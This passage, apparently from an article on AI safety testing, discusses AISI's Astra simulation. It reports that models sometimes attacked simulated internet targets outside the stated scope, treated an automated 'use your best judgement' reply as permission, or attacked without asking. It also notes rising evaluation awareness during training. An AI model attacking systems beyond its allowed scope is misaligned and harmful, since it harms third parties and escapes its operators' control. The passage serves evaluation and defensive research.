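Such cases should not be dismissed as extraneous failures. Customers also misconfigure systems and give unclear instructions, so similar incidents could well happen in service. Changing the suspected cause and repeating the test gives better evidence than arguing about it. In the Astra simulation, AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. The model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so ambiguous instructions could not have been the whole explanation.

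Help Net Security also reports behavior that a count of attacks would miss. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A developer could reduce this failure by having a person answer such requests or by making the automatic reply a refusal, but neither change would stop a model that attacks without asking.

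Developers can also increase capability in small steps. In the invented example, a developer who goes straight from c = 1 to c = 3 gets a failure rate of 0.1 without warning. One who stops at c = 1.5 and sorts the failures by cause will find that failures from the new mechanism have become ten times as common, even though the total failure rate has fallen. Extrapolating from those two points gives a rate of about 0.001 at c = 2, which is correct. The developer can then delay the next model or add safeguards before the new mechanism causes most failures.

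It is hard to know in advance whether a step in capability is short. AISI's network was unsolved with Sol but solved in every completed run with Astra, and a model's name or release date gives no indication of such a change. Testing versions saved during training allows shorter steps than testing only finished models. Apollo Research and OpenAI observed the rise in evaluation awareness within a single training run, so at least some changes become visible before training ends.

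Finally, developers have to retest every new model and estimate its failure rates using the methods for a fixed model. When a new failure appears, they should run the same test on older models too. AISI's figure of 29.2% for Astra would be much harder to interpret without the results for Sol and GPT-5.5. With all three, testers can check whether the failure was absent before or just rarer, and they can examine attempts separately from completed attacks.

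A list of past incidents is a good basis for these tests, but it covers only failures that someone has already seen. AISI calls detecting failures that have not occurred in earlier models "an urgent and open technical question". Testers are more likely to find such failures if they read a random sample of successful runs as well as failed ones, because an agent that completes its task in a forbidden way will otherwise count as a success.
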